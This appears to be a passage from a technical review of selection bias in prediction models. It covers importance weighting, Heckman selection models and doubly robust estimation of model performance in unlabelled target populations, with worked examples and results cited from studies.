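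At eight years, the weights for both stages removed 87% of the error in averages but only 43% of the error in relations between variables. Weighting can therefore produce small standardised mean differences (SMDs) while leaving much of the error in the relations that a model would learn. For example, mothers born in Norway had higher household incomes, with a standardised coefficient of 0.46 in the population. The coefficient was −0.02 among the mothers who answered after eight years, and weighting for both stages raised it to 0.32.

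Weighting only for dropout raised it to 0.08. Those weights make the remaining mothers resemble everyone who answered the first questionnaire, but that group was already unrepresentative. Many long-term studies can weight only for dropout, because they have no information about people who never joined.

### Weights in training

Developers can also use the weights in training, by choosing the model with the lowest weighted loss, which may or may not produce a better model. They can weight the test results whether or not they weighted the training, because a weighted test estimates a finished model's performance regardless of how it was produced.

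Weights help most when a model is too simple to be accurate for all inputs, like the earlier logistic regression on body temperature, because they determine where its errors fall. When the model has the right form, the result of Ge and colleagues supports unweighted training, and Zhang and colleagues prove for linear regression that weighting can only increase the expected error.

Even when a model has the wrong form, weighting may increase random error by more than it reduces bias. Zhang and colleagues trained linear regressions to predict birth weight from 2016 US birth records, then tested them on births in 2024. They used training samples of 50 to 200 births and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The table shows how far each method's average squared error exceeded that of the best method in each repetition.

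| Training births | No weights | Full weights | Partial weights, one power | Average of several powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01117 | 0.01423 | 0.01100 | 0.01031 |
| 100 | 0.00261 | 0.00349 | 0.00234 | 0.00217 |
| 150 | 0.00113 | 0.00183 | 0.00105 | 0.00077 |
| 200 | 0.00088 | 0.00099 | 0.00070 | 0.00051 |

The errors are in squared kilograms. Zhang and colleagues chose a single power for the partial weights by weighted cross-validation. For the last column, they combined models trained with 11 powers from 0 to 1. Full weights gave larger errors than no weights at every sample size, but the difference had almost disappeared at 200 births. Full weights might therefore give smaller errors in a much larger sample, where random error matters less. The differences are small in practical terms.

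When selection depends on the outcome, even a model of the right form learns the wrong relation. In a simulation in *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022), an unweighted model of the right form did as well as a weighted one when the mix of inputs differed between the data and the target population, but when the mix of outcomes differed, leaving out the weights produced much larger errors whether or not the model had the right form. The weights that correct for a different mix of outcomes are each outcome's frequency in the target population divided by its frequency in the data.

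### Neural networks that fit every case

Reweighting may have little effect on a large neural network, because the network can often classify every training case correctly, which leaves no errors to trade between heavily and lightly weighted cases. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training networks to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had largely disappeared.

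By then, an average of 82% of the networks trained with different importance weights agreed on the class of a test image, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same weights but different random starting points. Changing the weights therefore mattered no more than changing the starting point. The effect of the weights also faded in a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning.

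The shape of the usual loss function helps to explain this. For a correctly classified case with a large margin z, meaning that the network is far from changing its answer, the loss is approximately e^(−z). A weight w changes this to

w × e^(−z) = e^(−(z − log w)).

A weight of 5 is therefore equivalent to reducing the margin by log 5, or about 1.6. That is a large change when margins are about 2, but negligible when they reach 100. Training can keep increasing the margins after the model gets every training example right, so the weights gradually lose their influence. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analyzes this effect formally.

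One remedy is to change the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes losses that fall more slowly as the margin z grows, in proportion to z^(−α) for some positive α. Multiplying such a loss by the weight w is equivalent to dividing the margin by w^(1/α), so the weight still has a substantial effect however large the margins become.

Another remedy is to make it harder for the network to fit every case. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect. But the size of that effect depended on the strength of the penalty, so a weight of 5 no longer had a clear meaning. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies another method, retraining only the network's last layer. That layer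 may have too few parameters to fit every case, so some errors would remain and the weights could change which cases they fall on.

Stopping training early can also preserve the benefit of reweighting. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on images of four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and ten each of the other two. Without weights, the network had learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, but it did not begin to distinguish the rare ones from each other until step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighting makes the network learn common and rare classes at similar speeds, but training ends at the same solution with or without weights.

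*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion for cases spread unevenly across the inputs. Weighting brings the training loss closer to the population error, but long unweighted training can sometimes do the same by reducing the loss everywhere. This requires the data to contain some cases of each kind.

Recent experiments with reweighting give mixed results. Fang and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, after giving 40% of the training images wrong labels. They updated the weights throughout training, using 20,000 correctly labelled images as a guide. Accuracy rose from 57.7% without weights to 65.9% with the best version of their method. In a similar experiment on a smaller collection, the method gave mislabelled images weights close to zero, which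 in effect removed them from training. The benefit of reweighting fades as training continues if every image keeps a positive weight, but it need not fade when some images are removed in this way. These experiments tested wrong labels, so they do not show that reweighting would correct for kinds of image missing from the training data.

*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) tests a method that calculates weights from the features a network has learned, which are easier to compare than raw images. The test used photographs of objects from four sources. With networks pretrained on ImageNet, the method was the most accurate of those compared when the target was one of the four sources, but the least accurate when it was any of the other three.

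## What do selection models add when the causes of selection are unrecorded?

Reweighting does not remove all the bias when an unrecorded cause affects both inclusion and the outcome. A selection model is meant to estimate the bias that remains. It has one equation for who enters the data and another for their outcomes, and it estimates how strongly the unrecorded causes in the two equations are correlated. Economists developed the method to study wages, which they can observe only for people with jobs, who may be able to earn more than their education and age would suggest.

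### Heckman's two equations

The first equation describes inclusion, and the second describes the outcome:

S = 1 if g(W) + u > 0, and S = 0 otherwise,

Y = f(X) + ε, recorded only if S = 1.

W contains the variables that affect inclusion, and X contains the inputs that predict the outcome. In Heckman's original version, g and f are linear. The error terms u and ε stand for the unrecorded causes of inclusion and of the outcome, respectively. The model assumes that they are jointly normal with correlation ρ and standard deviations of 1 for u and σ for ε. If ρ is 0, the data are missing at random. If ρ is positive, people whose outcomes are higher than expected from their inputs are more likely to enter the data.

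Under this assumption, ε equals ρσu plus a remainder that is unrelated to u. A case enters the data only if u is greater than −g(W), and the average of a standard normal variable above that point is

λ = φ(g(W)) / Φ(g(W)),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left, which here equals the selection probability. This λ is the inverse Mills ratio. Since the remainder averages zero among the included cases,

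E[ε | W, S = 1] = ρσλ.

The ratio is large when inclusion is unlikely, because only people with an unusually high u get in. If ρσ is 0.5, the average outcome among included cases is too high by the following amounts:

| Selection probability | λ | Error in the average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.88 |

Suppose two groups both have a true average outcome of 10, but the data include half of group A and only a tenth of group B. The recorded averages are 10.40 for group A and 10.88 for group B, so group B appears to do better. Giving group B more weight would not correct this, because its average would still be 10.88.

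Heckman's correction has two steps:

1. Using both included and excluded cases, fit a probit regression of S on W. A probit resembles a logistic regression but uses the normal curve. Calculate λ for each included case from the result.
2. Using only the included cases, fit a linear regression of Y on X and λ.

The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the other coefficients describe f, the relation in the whole population. If the model's assumptions hold, a λ coefficient clearly different from zero is evidence that data are missing not at random. The usual standard errors from the second regression are wrong because λ is an estimate. Analysts need either a special formula or a bootstrap, which repeats both steps on resampled data. They can also fit the two equations together by maximum likelihood, which is more precise if the model is right. With both the two-step and maximum likelihood methods,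 they need the values of W for the excluded cases.

### The exclusion restriction

A credible correction usually needs a variable that affects inclusion but has no other connection with the outcome. This is called the exclusion restriction because the analyst includes the variable in W but excludes it from X.

For example, suppose a survey randomly assigns people to two interviewers. The first persuades half of their group to take part, and those participants' average outcome is 10.40. The second persuades a tenth of theirs, who average 10.88. Random assignment means the two full groups have the same true average, so selection must explain the gap of 0.48. The value of λ is 0.80 for the first interviewer's participants and 0.96 higher for the second's, so ρσ is 0.48 / 0.96, or 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 × 0.80 from 10.40 gives the true average of 10.

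One interviewer persuaded half of the people and the other a tenth, so extrapolating to everyone still depends on the normal distribution. If one of them had persuaded nearly everyone, that interviewer's average would have been close to the population average without any model.

Interviewer identity is a plausible choice in surveys that ask people to take an HIV test. A persuasive interviewer can change whether someone agrees to the test but not whether they have HIV. *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* adds that interviewers are probably assigned according to the survey's design, not the characteristics of the people they visit. Distance from a hospital would be a poor choice for a model of which patients get a scan. People who live far away may get fewer scans, but they may also wait until they are sicker to come in. The model would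 then count the effect of waiting as an effect of selection.

Without such a variable, W and X are the same, and the expected outcome among included cases is

f(X) + ρσλ(g(X)).

Here λ depends on X alone, so if f can take any shape, the average outcomes fit any value of ρσ equally well. Heckman's version estimates ρσ by assuming that f is a straight line and λ is a curve, so it attributes any matching curvature in the outcomes to selection. But λ is nearly straight over much of its range. Between selection probabilities of 16% and 84%, it departs from a straight line by at most about 0.11, so with ρσ at 0.5, the correction depends on detecting a bend of about 0.05 in the outcomes. Because λ is almost a linear combination of the other inputs, the regression can barely separate their effects, a problem called collinearity.

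Maximum likelihood also uses the shape of the errors. If errors are normally distributed in the population, selection on u skews them among the included cases. But errors can be skewed for other reasons, and the model may then indicate selection where there is none.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

If the outcome is yes or no, simply adding λ to the outcome equation is only an approximation. The bivariate probit instead gives the outcome a threshold too, with Y = 1 if f(X) + ε > 0, and sets the standard deviation of ε to 1. The probability that a person is in the data and has the outcome is then

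P(Y = 1, S = 1) = Φ₂(f(X), g(W); ρ),

where Φ₂ is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ both fall below the given values. Maximum likelihood fits the model to three kinds of people: those excluded, those included with the outcome and those included without it.

Suppose that half of a population has a disease, half agrees to a test, and ρ is −0.5. The formula gives 1/6 as the share of the population that has the disease and takes the test. A third of the tested people are therefore ill, compared with two thirds of the untested.

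Palma, Marra and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates*, applied a model of this kind to surveys in seven African countries. Of 142,706 eligible adults, 84.1% gave blood for an HIV test. The model used the interviewer's identity for the exclusion restriction, and interviewers' consent rates ranged from 60% to 100%. Palma and colleagues also relaxed the normality assumption by trying 19 copulas, functions that describe how two error terms depend on each other, and choosing the best-fitting one. The table shows the estimated share of men with HIV. Multiple imputation fills in missing results repeatedly from recorded characteristics and, like weighting, assumes that data are missing at random.

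| Country | Men tested | Tested men only | Weighting | Multiple imputation | Selection model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 84.0% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 7.9% |
| Uganda | 92.1% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Malawi | 69.8% | 8.2% | 8.9% | 16.5% | 9.2% |
| Zambia | 71.0% | 8.8% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| Zimbabwe | 74.6% | 11.5% | 12.0% | 14.9% | 13.5% |
| Lesotho | 76.7% | 19.7% | 19.3% | 19.1% | 24.3% |
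| Eswatini | 78.8% | 19.9% | 19.9% | 18.9% | 20.8% |

The Tanzanian estimate that 7.9% of all men have HIV implies a rate of about 32% among untested men, nearly ten times the 3.3% among tested men. That is possible if men who suspect they are infected avoid the test, but it is a large difference to infer from a model.

Comparing interviewers provides a partial check. If people with HIV refuse testing more often, interviewers who persuade more people should find a higher HIV rate among those they test. Palma and colleagues found this pattern to be significant in Eswatini, Zambia and Zimbabwe but not in Tanzania or Lesotho, where the model made its largest corrections for men. Its absence is a reason to doubt those two estimates, although differences between regions could hide the pattern. In Malawi and Zambia, estimates from the two methods that assume data are missing at random differed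 from each other by more than the selection model's estimates differed from those produced by weighting, so the choice of prediction model can matter as much as the assumption about missingness.

A second exclusion variable can test whether the answer depends on the first. *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* used interviewers and then gift vouchers, which may encourage people to take part. Among tested women, 27% had HIV. Assuming normally distributed errors, the selection model estimated 35% using interviewers and 33% using vouchers. This agreement is encouraging, but the 95% interval for the voucher estimate ran from 23% to 42%. That range includes 27%, so the voucher estimate alone was compatible with no selection bias.

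### From coefficients to predictions

Heckman wanted unbiased coefficients, such as the effect of a year of schooling on wages, but a developer usually wants accurate predictions, and the right prediction depends on which people the model will be used for. O'Neill (2025), in *Type 2 Tobit Sample Selection Models with Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*, distinguishes two cases. Predictions for people who will pass through the same selection process should include the term ρσλ, and an ordinary machine learning model trained on the included cases should do just as well. Predictions for everyone should use f(X) alone.

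For group B in the earlier example, the best prediction is 10.88 for included people and 10.00 for the whole group. For excluded people it is about 9.90, because their u is lower than average. A correction designed for the whole population would therefore make predictions worse for people like those already in the data.

Like reweighting, selection models can add so much random error when they remove bias that predictions get worse overall. In the lending data of Kozodoi and colleagues, the two-step Heckman model predicted defaults about as well as a model with no correction, and the bivariate probit did worse.

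In simulations by Brewer and Carlson (2024), reported in *Addressing sample selection bias for machine learning methods*, selection on unrecorded causes increased the prediction error of popular machine learning methods. Weighting often increased it further, as did adding the variables that affect selection to the model's inputs. An exclusion variable is a misleading input because it predicts the outcome among included cases even if it is irrelevant in the population, as the two interviewers' averages of 10.40 and 10.88 show. Brewer and Carlson reduced the error by estimating the effect of selection and removing it before training. They also used the results of US state governors who had run for re-election to predict the vote shares of governors if they ran. Ignoring selection led to substantially higher predictions, which makes sense if governors who expect to lose tend not to run.

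### Selection models with machine learning

O'Neill replaces the linear functions f and g with sums of many small decision trees, based on Bayesian additive regression trees (BART). In one simulation, the outcome depended on the inputs through a sine wave, the errors were normal and a valid exclusion variable was available. Each model was trained on 2,500 cases and then used to predict outcomes for the whole population. The table gives each model's error relative to that of ordinary BART, and the share of its 95% intervals that contained the true value when ρ was 0.9. The "soft" versions make smoother predictions.

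| Model | Error, ρ = 0 | Error, ρ = 0.45 | Error, ρ = 0.9 | Intervals correct, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 68% |
| Soft BART | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 55% |
| Linear selection model | 2.35 | 1.54 | 0.99 | 20% |
| Soft BART with selection | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 91% |

The correction did almost no harm when there was no selection on unrecorded causes, and it helped greatly when there was a lot. The linear selection model did badly because it could not represent the sine wave. Adding the estimated λ to the inputs of soft BART may be enough. In another of O'Neill's simulations, which estimated how a treatment's effect varied between people, this simpler approach was as accurate as the full selection model.

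Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, combined a linear inclusion equation with neural networks for the outcome. Each method trained five networks from different starting points and used their disagreement to widen its prediction intervals. The simulated data contained 2,000 cases, about half of them with recorded outcomes, and ρ was 0.9. Howe then measured how many of the 90% intervals were correct for kinds of case with at most a 30% chance of inclusion:

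| Method | With an exclusion variable | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% | 28.8% |
| Two-step selection model | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| Joint selection model | 89.1% | 84.7% |

With the exclusion variable, the two-step model's average prediction was off by 0.002, compared with 0.441 for the uncorrected networks. The uncorrected networks had all learned the same wrong relation, so their predictions were similar and their intervals were too narrow.

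Weighting did worse than no correction, with 43.1% of intervals correct, even though Howe used the exact selection probabilities given the recorded variables. The cases least likely to enter the data got the largest weights, and their errors were the most inflated. Weighting worked in the earlier heart-tracing simulation because the selection probabilities there also took account of the hidden clinical sign.

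Without an exclusion variable, the joint model's intervals contained the true outcomes 84.7% of the time, mainly because its five networks disagreed so much that the intervals were very wide. This coverage is misleading, since the model's predictions were off by an average of 0.582 and it estimated ρ as 0.14 instead of 0.9.

Howe also tested the method on real data about Californian house prices and wine quality, after hiding half of the outcomes by a known rule. In the under-represented regions, the two-step model's calibration error was 0.051 for houses and 0.138 for wine, compared with 0.201 and 0.223 without correction. Networks trained on the complete data achieved 0.026 and 0.049. However, the rule for hiding outcomes included a valid exclusion variable and a link to the outcome like the one the model assumes. So neither O'Neill's simulations nor Howe's experiments show how often these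 conditions hold in practice.

*Domain Generalization via Heckman-type Selection Models* treats each data source as a non-random sample from one underlying population and estimates the selection probabilities for each source in order to predict outcomes in sources absent from training. *Double machine learning for causal inference in a multivariate sample selection model* (2025) allows for several selection rules at once, but it estimates treatment effects rather than predicting individual outcomes.

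### Criticisms and replies

Selection models are often criticized for producing unstable estimates. Howe fitted Heckman models to public tables of machine learning results, where researchers choose which benchmarks to report, and had no exclusion variable. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation ρ was exactly 1 or −1, which would mean that the unrecorded causes of reporting a result completely determined its error. Such estimates usually mean that the data contain too little information to estimate ρ.

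Flexible models can make the instability worse. When Howe trained both equations together from the start, the neural network fitted the effect of selection as part of f, and in one test the estimated correlation ρ was 0.16 instead of 0.8. Fixing ρ at 0 for the first 100 of 1,500 training passes solved the problem when an exclusion variable was available. Howe recommends the two-step method as the default because it does not need this adjustment.

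Critics also object to the assumption that errors follow a normal distribution, and one reply is to use a more flexible one. *Symmetric generalized Heckman models* (2022) allows a family of symmetric distributions, including Student's t, in which extreme errors are more common than under the normal, and reports a better fit than earlier versions. O'Neill proposes a mixture of several normal distributions, and Palma and colleagues' copulas serve a similar purpose. A better fit is useful evidence about the included cases, but two models can fit those cases equally well and imply different outcomes for the excluded ones, so fit alone cannot show which model is right.

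The exclusion restriction is also hard to test. *Estimating Government Worker Skills* (2026) models wages by combining the inverse Mills ratio with gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees. It checks the restriction by adding the exclusion variable to the wage equation, and finds that the variable is not significant (p = 0.30). This is weak support because an imprecise estimate can also be non-significant, and because only the curvature of λ separates the variable's direct effect from selection once the variable is in the wage equation. The test therefore relies on the distributional assumption that the restriction was supposed to make less important.

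Mai and Wu (2023), in *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model*, propose using an algorithm to choose which variables to exclude from the outcome equation, based on how well the model fits and on the estimated correlation between the errors. This saves work when there are many candidates, and they report better predictions than other regression methods. But a variable can seem irrelevant among the included cases because its real effect and the effect of selection cancel out. Knowing how the data arose, for example that interviewers were assigned at random, is a better reason to exclude a variable. A poor choice can make the model worse than no correction, as in a simulation Mai and Wu cite, where ordinary regression on the biased data beat Heckman models that lacked a valid exclusion restriction.

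Developers who have a valid exclusion variable don't have to assume a normal distribution. Chen and colleagues tested an alternative on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers with different standards, made the officers' decisions depend partly on an artificial unrecorded factor, and hid the outcomes of rejected applicants. Weighting by the recorded inputs did about as well as no correction. Training on the range of outcome probabilities compatible with the officers' records was more accurate, and its advantage grew as the unrecorded factor became stronger. It was more accurate than the exact formula even when that formula's extra assumption was true, perhaps because the formula divides by a quantity that is hard to estimate.

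Without a good exclusion variable, analysts can set ρ to several plausible values instead of estimating it, and report how the answer changes. Mai and Wu describe earlier research that derived uncertainty intervals this way. For group B, whose recorded average is 10.88, the estimated population average falls from 10.88 to 10.00 as ρσ rises from 0 to 0.5. The width of that range depends on which values of ρσ the analyst considers plausible, but the bounds discussed in a later section can avoid the two-equation model.

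## How can performance be estimated in a population without labels?

A hospital considering a diagnostic model usually has its own patients' records, but not the outcomes that the model predicts. The developer has tested the model elsewhere, on patients with known outcomes. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) describes how to combine the two sources of data to estimate the model's performance at the new hospital. It introduces the term "prediction error modifier" for a variable associated with the size of a model's errors. In the earlier example, membership in group A or B is a prediction error modifier, because the model is wrong for 5% of group A and 30% of group B.

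The two basic methods are reweighting and loss regression. In reweighting, analysts weight the labelled cases (those with known outcomes) to resemble the new hospital's patients, then average the weighted losses. In loss regression, they train a second model on the labelled cases to predict the first model's loss from the inputs, then average those predictions over the new hospital's patients.

In the example, group A makes up 90% of the labelled cases but half of the new hospital's patients. The uncorrected error rate is 7.5%. Weighting corrects it to 17.5%, the true rate at the new hospital, just as it corrected the accuracy to 82.5% earlier. Loss regression gives the same answer:

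0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%.

For a yes-or-no outcome, an analyst can calculate a model's expected loss from its prediction and the outcome's probability. If a model gives a 30% risk to patients whose true risk is 50%, its expected squared error is 0.5 × 0.7² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.29. The analyst has to estimate the true risk from the labelled cases. Using the model's own 30% instead would give 0.21, but this assumes the model's predictions are accurate, which is what the analyst wants to test.

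### Combining the two routes

A doubly robust estimate starts with the loss regression and uses the weighted labelled cases to correct its mistakes:

estimate = target average of ĥ(X) + labelled average of ŵ(X) × [loss − ĥ(X)],

where ĥ(X) is the predicted loss and ŵ(X) the estimated weight. If the loss predictions are correct, the differences in brackets average zero for every kind of case, so the weights do not matter. If the weights are correct, the second term equals the average mistake of the loss regression in the target population.

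Suppose the loss regression predicts 10% for everyone. The actual loss is 5 points lower in group A and 20 points higher in group B, so with correct weights the correction is 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 20 = 7.5 points. The estimate is 10 + 7.5 = 17.5%.

| Weights for A and B | Predicted loss for A and B | Weighting alone | Loss regression alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (0.56 and 5) | Correct (5% and 30%) | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
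| 1 and 1 | Correct | 7.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Correct | 10% and 10% | 17.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| 0.67 and 4 | 5% and 25% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 17.0% |
| 1 and 1 | 10% and 10% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 7.5% |

The fourth row is probably the most realistic, since both models are usually somewhat wrong. Apart from chance, the error of the doubly robust estimate is

labelled average of [w(X) − ŵ(X)] × [ĥ(X) − h(X)],

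where w and h are the correct weight and loss. Here that is 0.1 × (5 − 4) × (25 − 30), or −0.5 points, compared with −2.5 points for either route alone. But when both models are badly wrong, as in the last row, the combination can be worse than one of its parts. In the lending data of Kozodoi and colleagues, a doubly robust estimate did worse than no correction at all.

Because the two errors multiply, analysts can use flexible machine learning methods even though their errors shrink slowly as the sample grows. If each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), their product shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the usual rate for sampling error, and ordinary confidence intervals work in large samples. Analysts also fit the two models on separate cases from the ones they apply them to, so that no case's loss is used to predict itself. This combination is called double machine learning.

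*Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) compared the methods on 1,000 simulated datasets. The uncorrected estimate of the loss was 12% too low. When one of the two models had the wrong form, the method that relied only on that model was biased, but the doubly robust estimate was not. When both had the wrong form, every estimate was biased.

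They then evaluated a lung-cancer model for Americans eligible for screening. The labelled cases came from one arm of a large screening trial, which had 25,825 participants with complete data. They used half of these participants to train the model and half to test it. The target sample was 189 people from a national health survey, which had not followed them to see who developed cancer. The estimated Brier score was 0.052 with weighting, 0.049 with loss regression and 0.049 with the doubly robust method, all substantially higher than the uncorrected figure. The doubly robust method gives extra protection against a wrong model, but its standard error was 37% larger than that of loss regression. The agreement between the methods is some reassurance about the models behind the weighting and the loss regression, but all three methods assume that people with the same inputs had the same risk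 in the trial as in the target population.

### When the first hospital tested only some patients

The hospital that supplied the labelled cases may have outcomes only for patients whom its doctors chose to test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, derive a formula that covers both this problem and the difference between hospitals. Let S be 1 if the first hospital recorded a patient's outcome, π(X) the chance of that for patients with inputs X, and μ(X) the average loss among those whose outcomes it recorded. Then

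target loss = target average of μ(X)

= first hospital's average of [p_target(X) / p_first(X)] × [S / π(X)] × loss,

where the p terms measure how common inputs X are at each hospital. If a kind of patient is twice as common at the new hospital and the first hospital tested a quarter of such patients, each tested one counts 2 × 4 = 8 times. The formula requires four assumptions:

1. At the first hospital, patients with the same inputs had the same outcome probability whether or not doctors tested them.
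2. Patients with the same inputs have the same outcome probability at both hospitals.
3. Every kind of patient at the first hospital had at least some minimum chance of being tested.
4. No kind of patient is more than a fixed number of times as common at the new hospital as at the first.

The first assumption says that data are missing at random, the second is covariate shift, and the last two together provide overlap.

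Ulichney and Coston built a doubly robust estimate from this formula and tested it on American intensive-care records. They trained a model on data from one hospital and estimated its error at three others, whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. They used real inputs but simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true error. Older patients were at higher risk but less likely to be tested. About 30% of patients had recorded outcomes.

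The new estimate had the least bias at all three hospitals. Correcting only for the difference between hospitals overestimated the error, and did so more as testing became more selective. Correcting only for selective testing was about right at the original hospital but biased at the others. Weighting for both problems without a loss regression was also biased. The new estimate's advantage was less consistent for typical total error, which includes random variation. At each of two hospitals, one of the partial corrections did about as well, and at the third the results were too uncertain to rank the methods.

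The comparison slightly understates what the first of these partial corrections, the method of Morrison and colleagues, can do. Ulichney and Coston calculated its weights by comparing all of the first hospital's patients with the new hospital's. If an analyst compares only the first hospital's tested patients with the new hospital's patients, the same method corrects for both problems under the same assumptions. The newer version has the advantage of using untested patients to help estimate the chance of testing.

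Ulichney and Coston also used real results from four laboratory tests, including one for BNP, a marker of strain on the heart. At two hospitals, correcting only for selective testing gave a significantly lower estimate of the error for BNP than correcting for both problems. The untested patients have no results, so the data cannot show which estimate is right. The first assumption is also doubtful here, because doctors often order a BNP test because of symptoms, and the inputs were only demographics, admission details and type of unit.

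### Estimating the AUC

The AUC is based on comparisons between pairs of cases, so it cannot be calculated by averaging the losses of individual cases. *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model* (Li, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) proposes three ways to estimate it for a target population without outcome data. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues, 2024) extends these methods to labelled data from several studies.

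The weighting estimate takes every labelled pair of an ill person i and a well person j, and multiplies their weights:

AUC = Σ w_i w_j × [score_i > score_j] / Σ w_i w_j,

where the bracket is 1 if the ill person has the higher score and 0 if not, with ties counting half. The second estimate uses pairs of people from the target population. Their outcomes are unknown, so each pair counts m(X_i) × [1 − m(X_j)], the predicted chance that the first person is ill and the second is well. The doubly robust version adds the two sets of pairs and subtracts the predicted counts for the weighted labelled pairs.

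In the earlier example of three groups with risks of 10%, 50% and 90%, the AUC is 0.90 if a developer tests 100 people from the lowest-risk group, 20 from the middle and 100 from the highest. For the sample to represent a hospital with equal numbers in each group, each person from the middle group needs five times the weight of anyone else. AUC compares pairs of people, and a pair's weight is the product of its members' weights, so a pair with one person from the middle group counts five times and a pair with two counts 25 times. The weighted AUC is 0.86, which is correct for the hospital, but multiplying the weights lets a few people have a very large influence on the result.

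Steingrimsson and colleagues applied the three estimates to another lung-cancer model, using participants in two screening trials as the labelled sample and 219 people from a national survey as the target sample. They used the trial data to choose the threshold for flagging people.

| Measure | Trial participants, uncorrected | Eligible Americans, doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.700 | 0.689 |
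| Sensitivity | 61% | 84% |
| Specificity | 67% | 41% |
| Brier score | 0.054 | 0.082 |

The AUC hardly changed, but the model would flag 59% of eligible Americans who do not develop lung cancer, compared with 33% in the trials. Survey respondents had smoked for longer on average, so more of them probably exceeded the threshold. A hospital that looked only at the AUC would not expect so many false alarms.

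*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (Shi, Liu and Zhou, 2026) presents a method for evaluating models trained on cheap substitute labels, such as an AI system's guesses. The method uses true outcomes from one source and substitute labels from another, with separate weights for each. Shi, Liu and Zhou checked its AUC estimates against real outcomes that they had kept hidden.

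The first test involved predicting which Californians earned more than $50,000, using 447 true outcomes and 552 substitute labels. The estimated AUC for the target population was 0.707 with predicted outcomes alone, 0.838 after correction with the true outcomes, and 0.866 with the full method (95% interval 0.822 to 0.911). The AUC calculated from the hidden outcomes was 0.855.

The full method did less well in the second test, on people's preferences between chatbots' answers. It estimated an AUC of 0.848 (0.814 to 0.881), but the AUC calculated from the hidden preferences was 0.810 to 0.812, just below the interval. The published differences imply that both simpler estimates were closer, at about 0.797 for predicted outcomes alone and 0.825 with only the true-outcome correction. Shi and colleagues point out that the comparison is inexact, because their method estimates the AUC of an ideal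 model, while the hidden preferences give the AUC of the models they trained.

### Which assumptions the data can check

Analysts can partly check overlap by looking for patients at the new hospital who resemble none of the labelled cases. This matters because loss regression produces an answer even without overlap. If the labelled cases included nobody from group B, the regression might predict a 5% loss for everyone. The doubly robust estimate would also be 5%, because the prediction fits group A perfectly.

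Researchers cannot directly check from the data whether untested patients, or patients at the new hospital, have the same outcome probability as labelled patients with the same inputs. Steingrimsson, Robertson and colleagues, in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, call the assumption that this holds across the two populations untestable and sometimes controversial. Ulichney and Coston simulated a case where the assumption fails for untested patients by making both testing and the outcome depend on an unrecorded variable. Every estimate became more biased as that variable's influence grew. Their own estimate was among the best when the influence was mild or moderate, but all the estimates were unreliable once it was strong enough.

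The earlier example of 1,000 people shows why double robustness does not help. Suppose a model trained on the tested people predicts illness for everyone with a normal examination (X = 0) and health for everyone else. Among the tested, it is wrong for 33% of people with X = 0 and 20% of those with X = 1. Each group makes up half of the population, so weighting, loss regression and the doubly robust estimate all give an error rate of about 27%. The true rate is 50%, because 80% of all people with X = 0 are well. The weights and the loss predictions are both correct for the recorded inputs, so neither contains an error that the other could correct.

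Adjusting for more variables than the model uses can make the assumptions more plausible. *Doubly Robust Augmented Model Accuracy Transfer Inference with High Dimensional Features* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2022) evaluates a model that predicts type 2 diabetes from a small set of predictors, including genetic ones. To adjust for differences between two groups of patients, it proposes adding diagnosis codes, prescriptions, laboratory tests and terms from doctors' notes to these predictors. Patients with the same genes may have different risks in the two groups, but this is less likely if their medical records also match. But weights and predictions based on so many variables are harder to estimate.

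Knowing how common the outcome is at the new hospital provides a partial check. In the example, the tested people's results imply that 43% of the population is ill, but the true figure is 20%. Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues suggest multiplying everyone's odds of illness by a single factor to match the known figure. Here the factor is about 0.26, which raises the estimated error rate from 27% to 36%. That is still too low, because selection distorted the odds only for people with X = 0.

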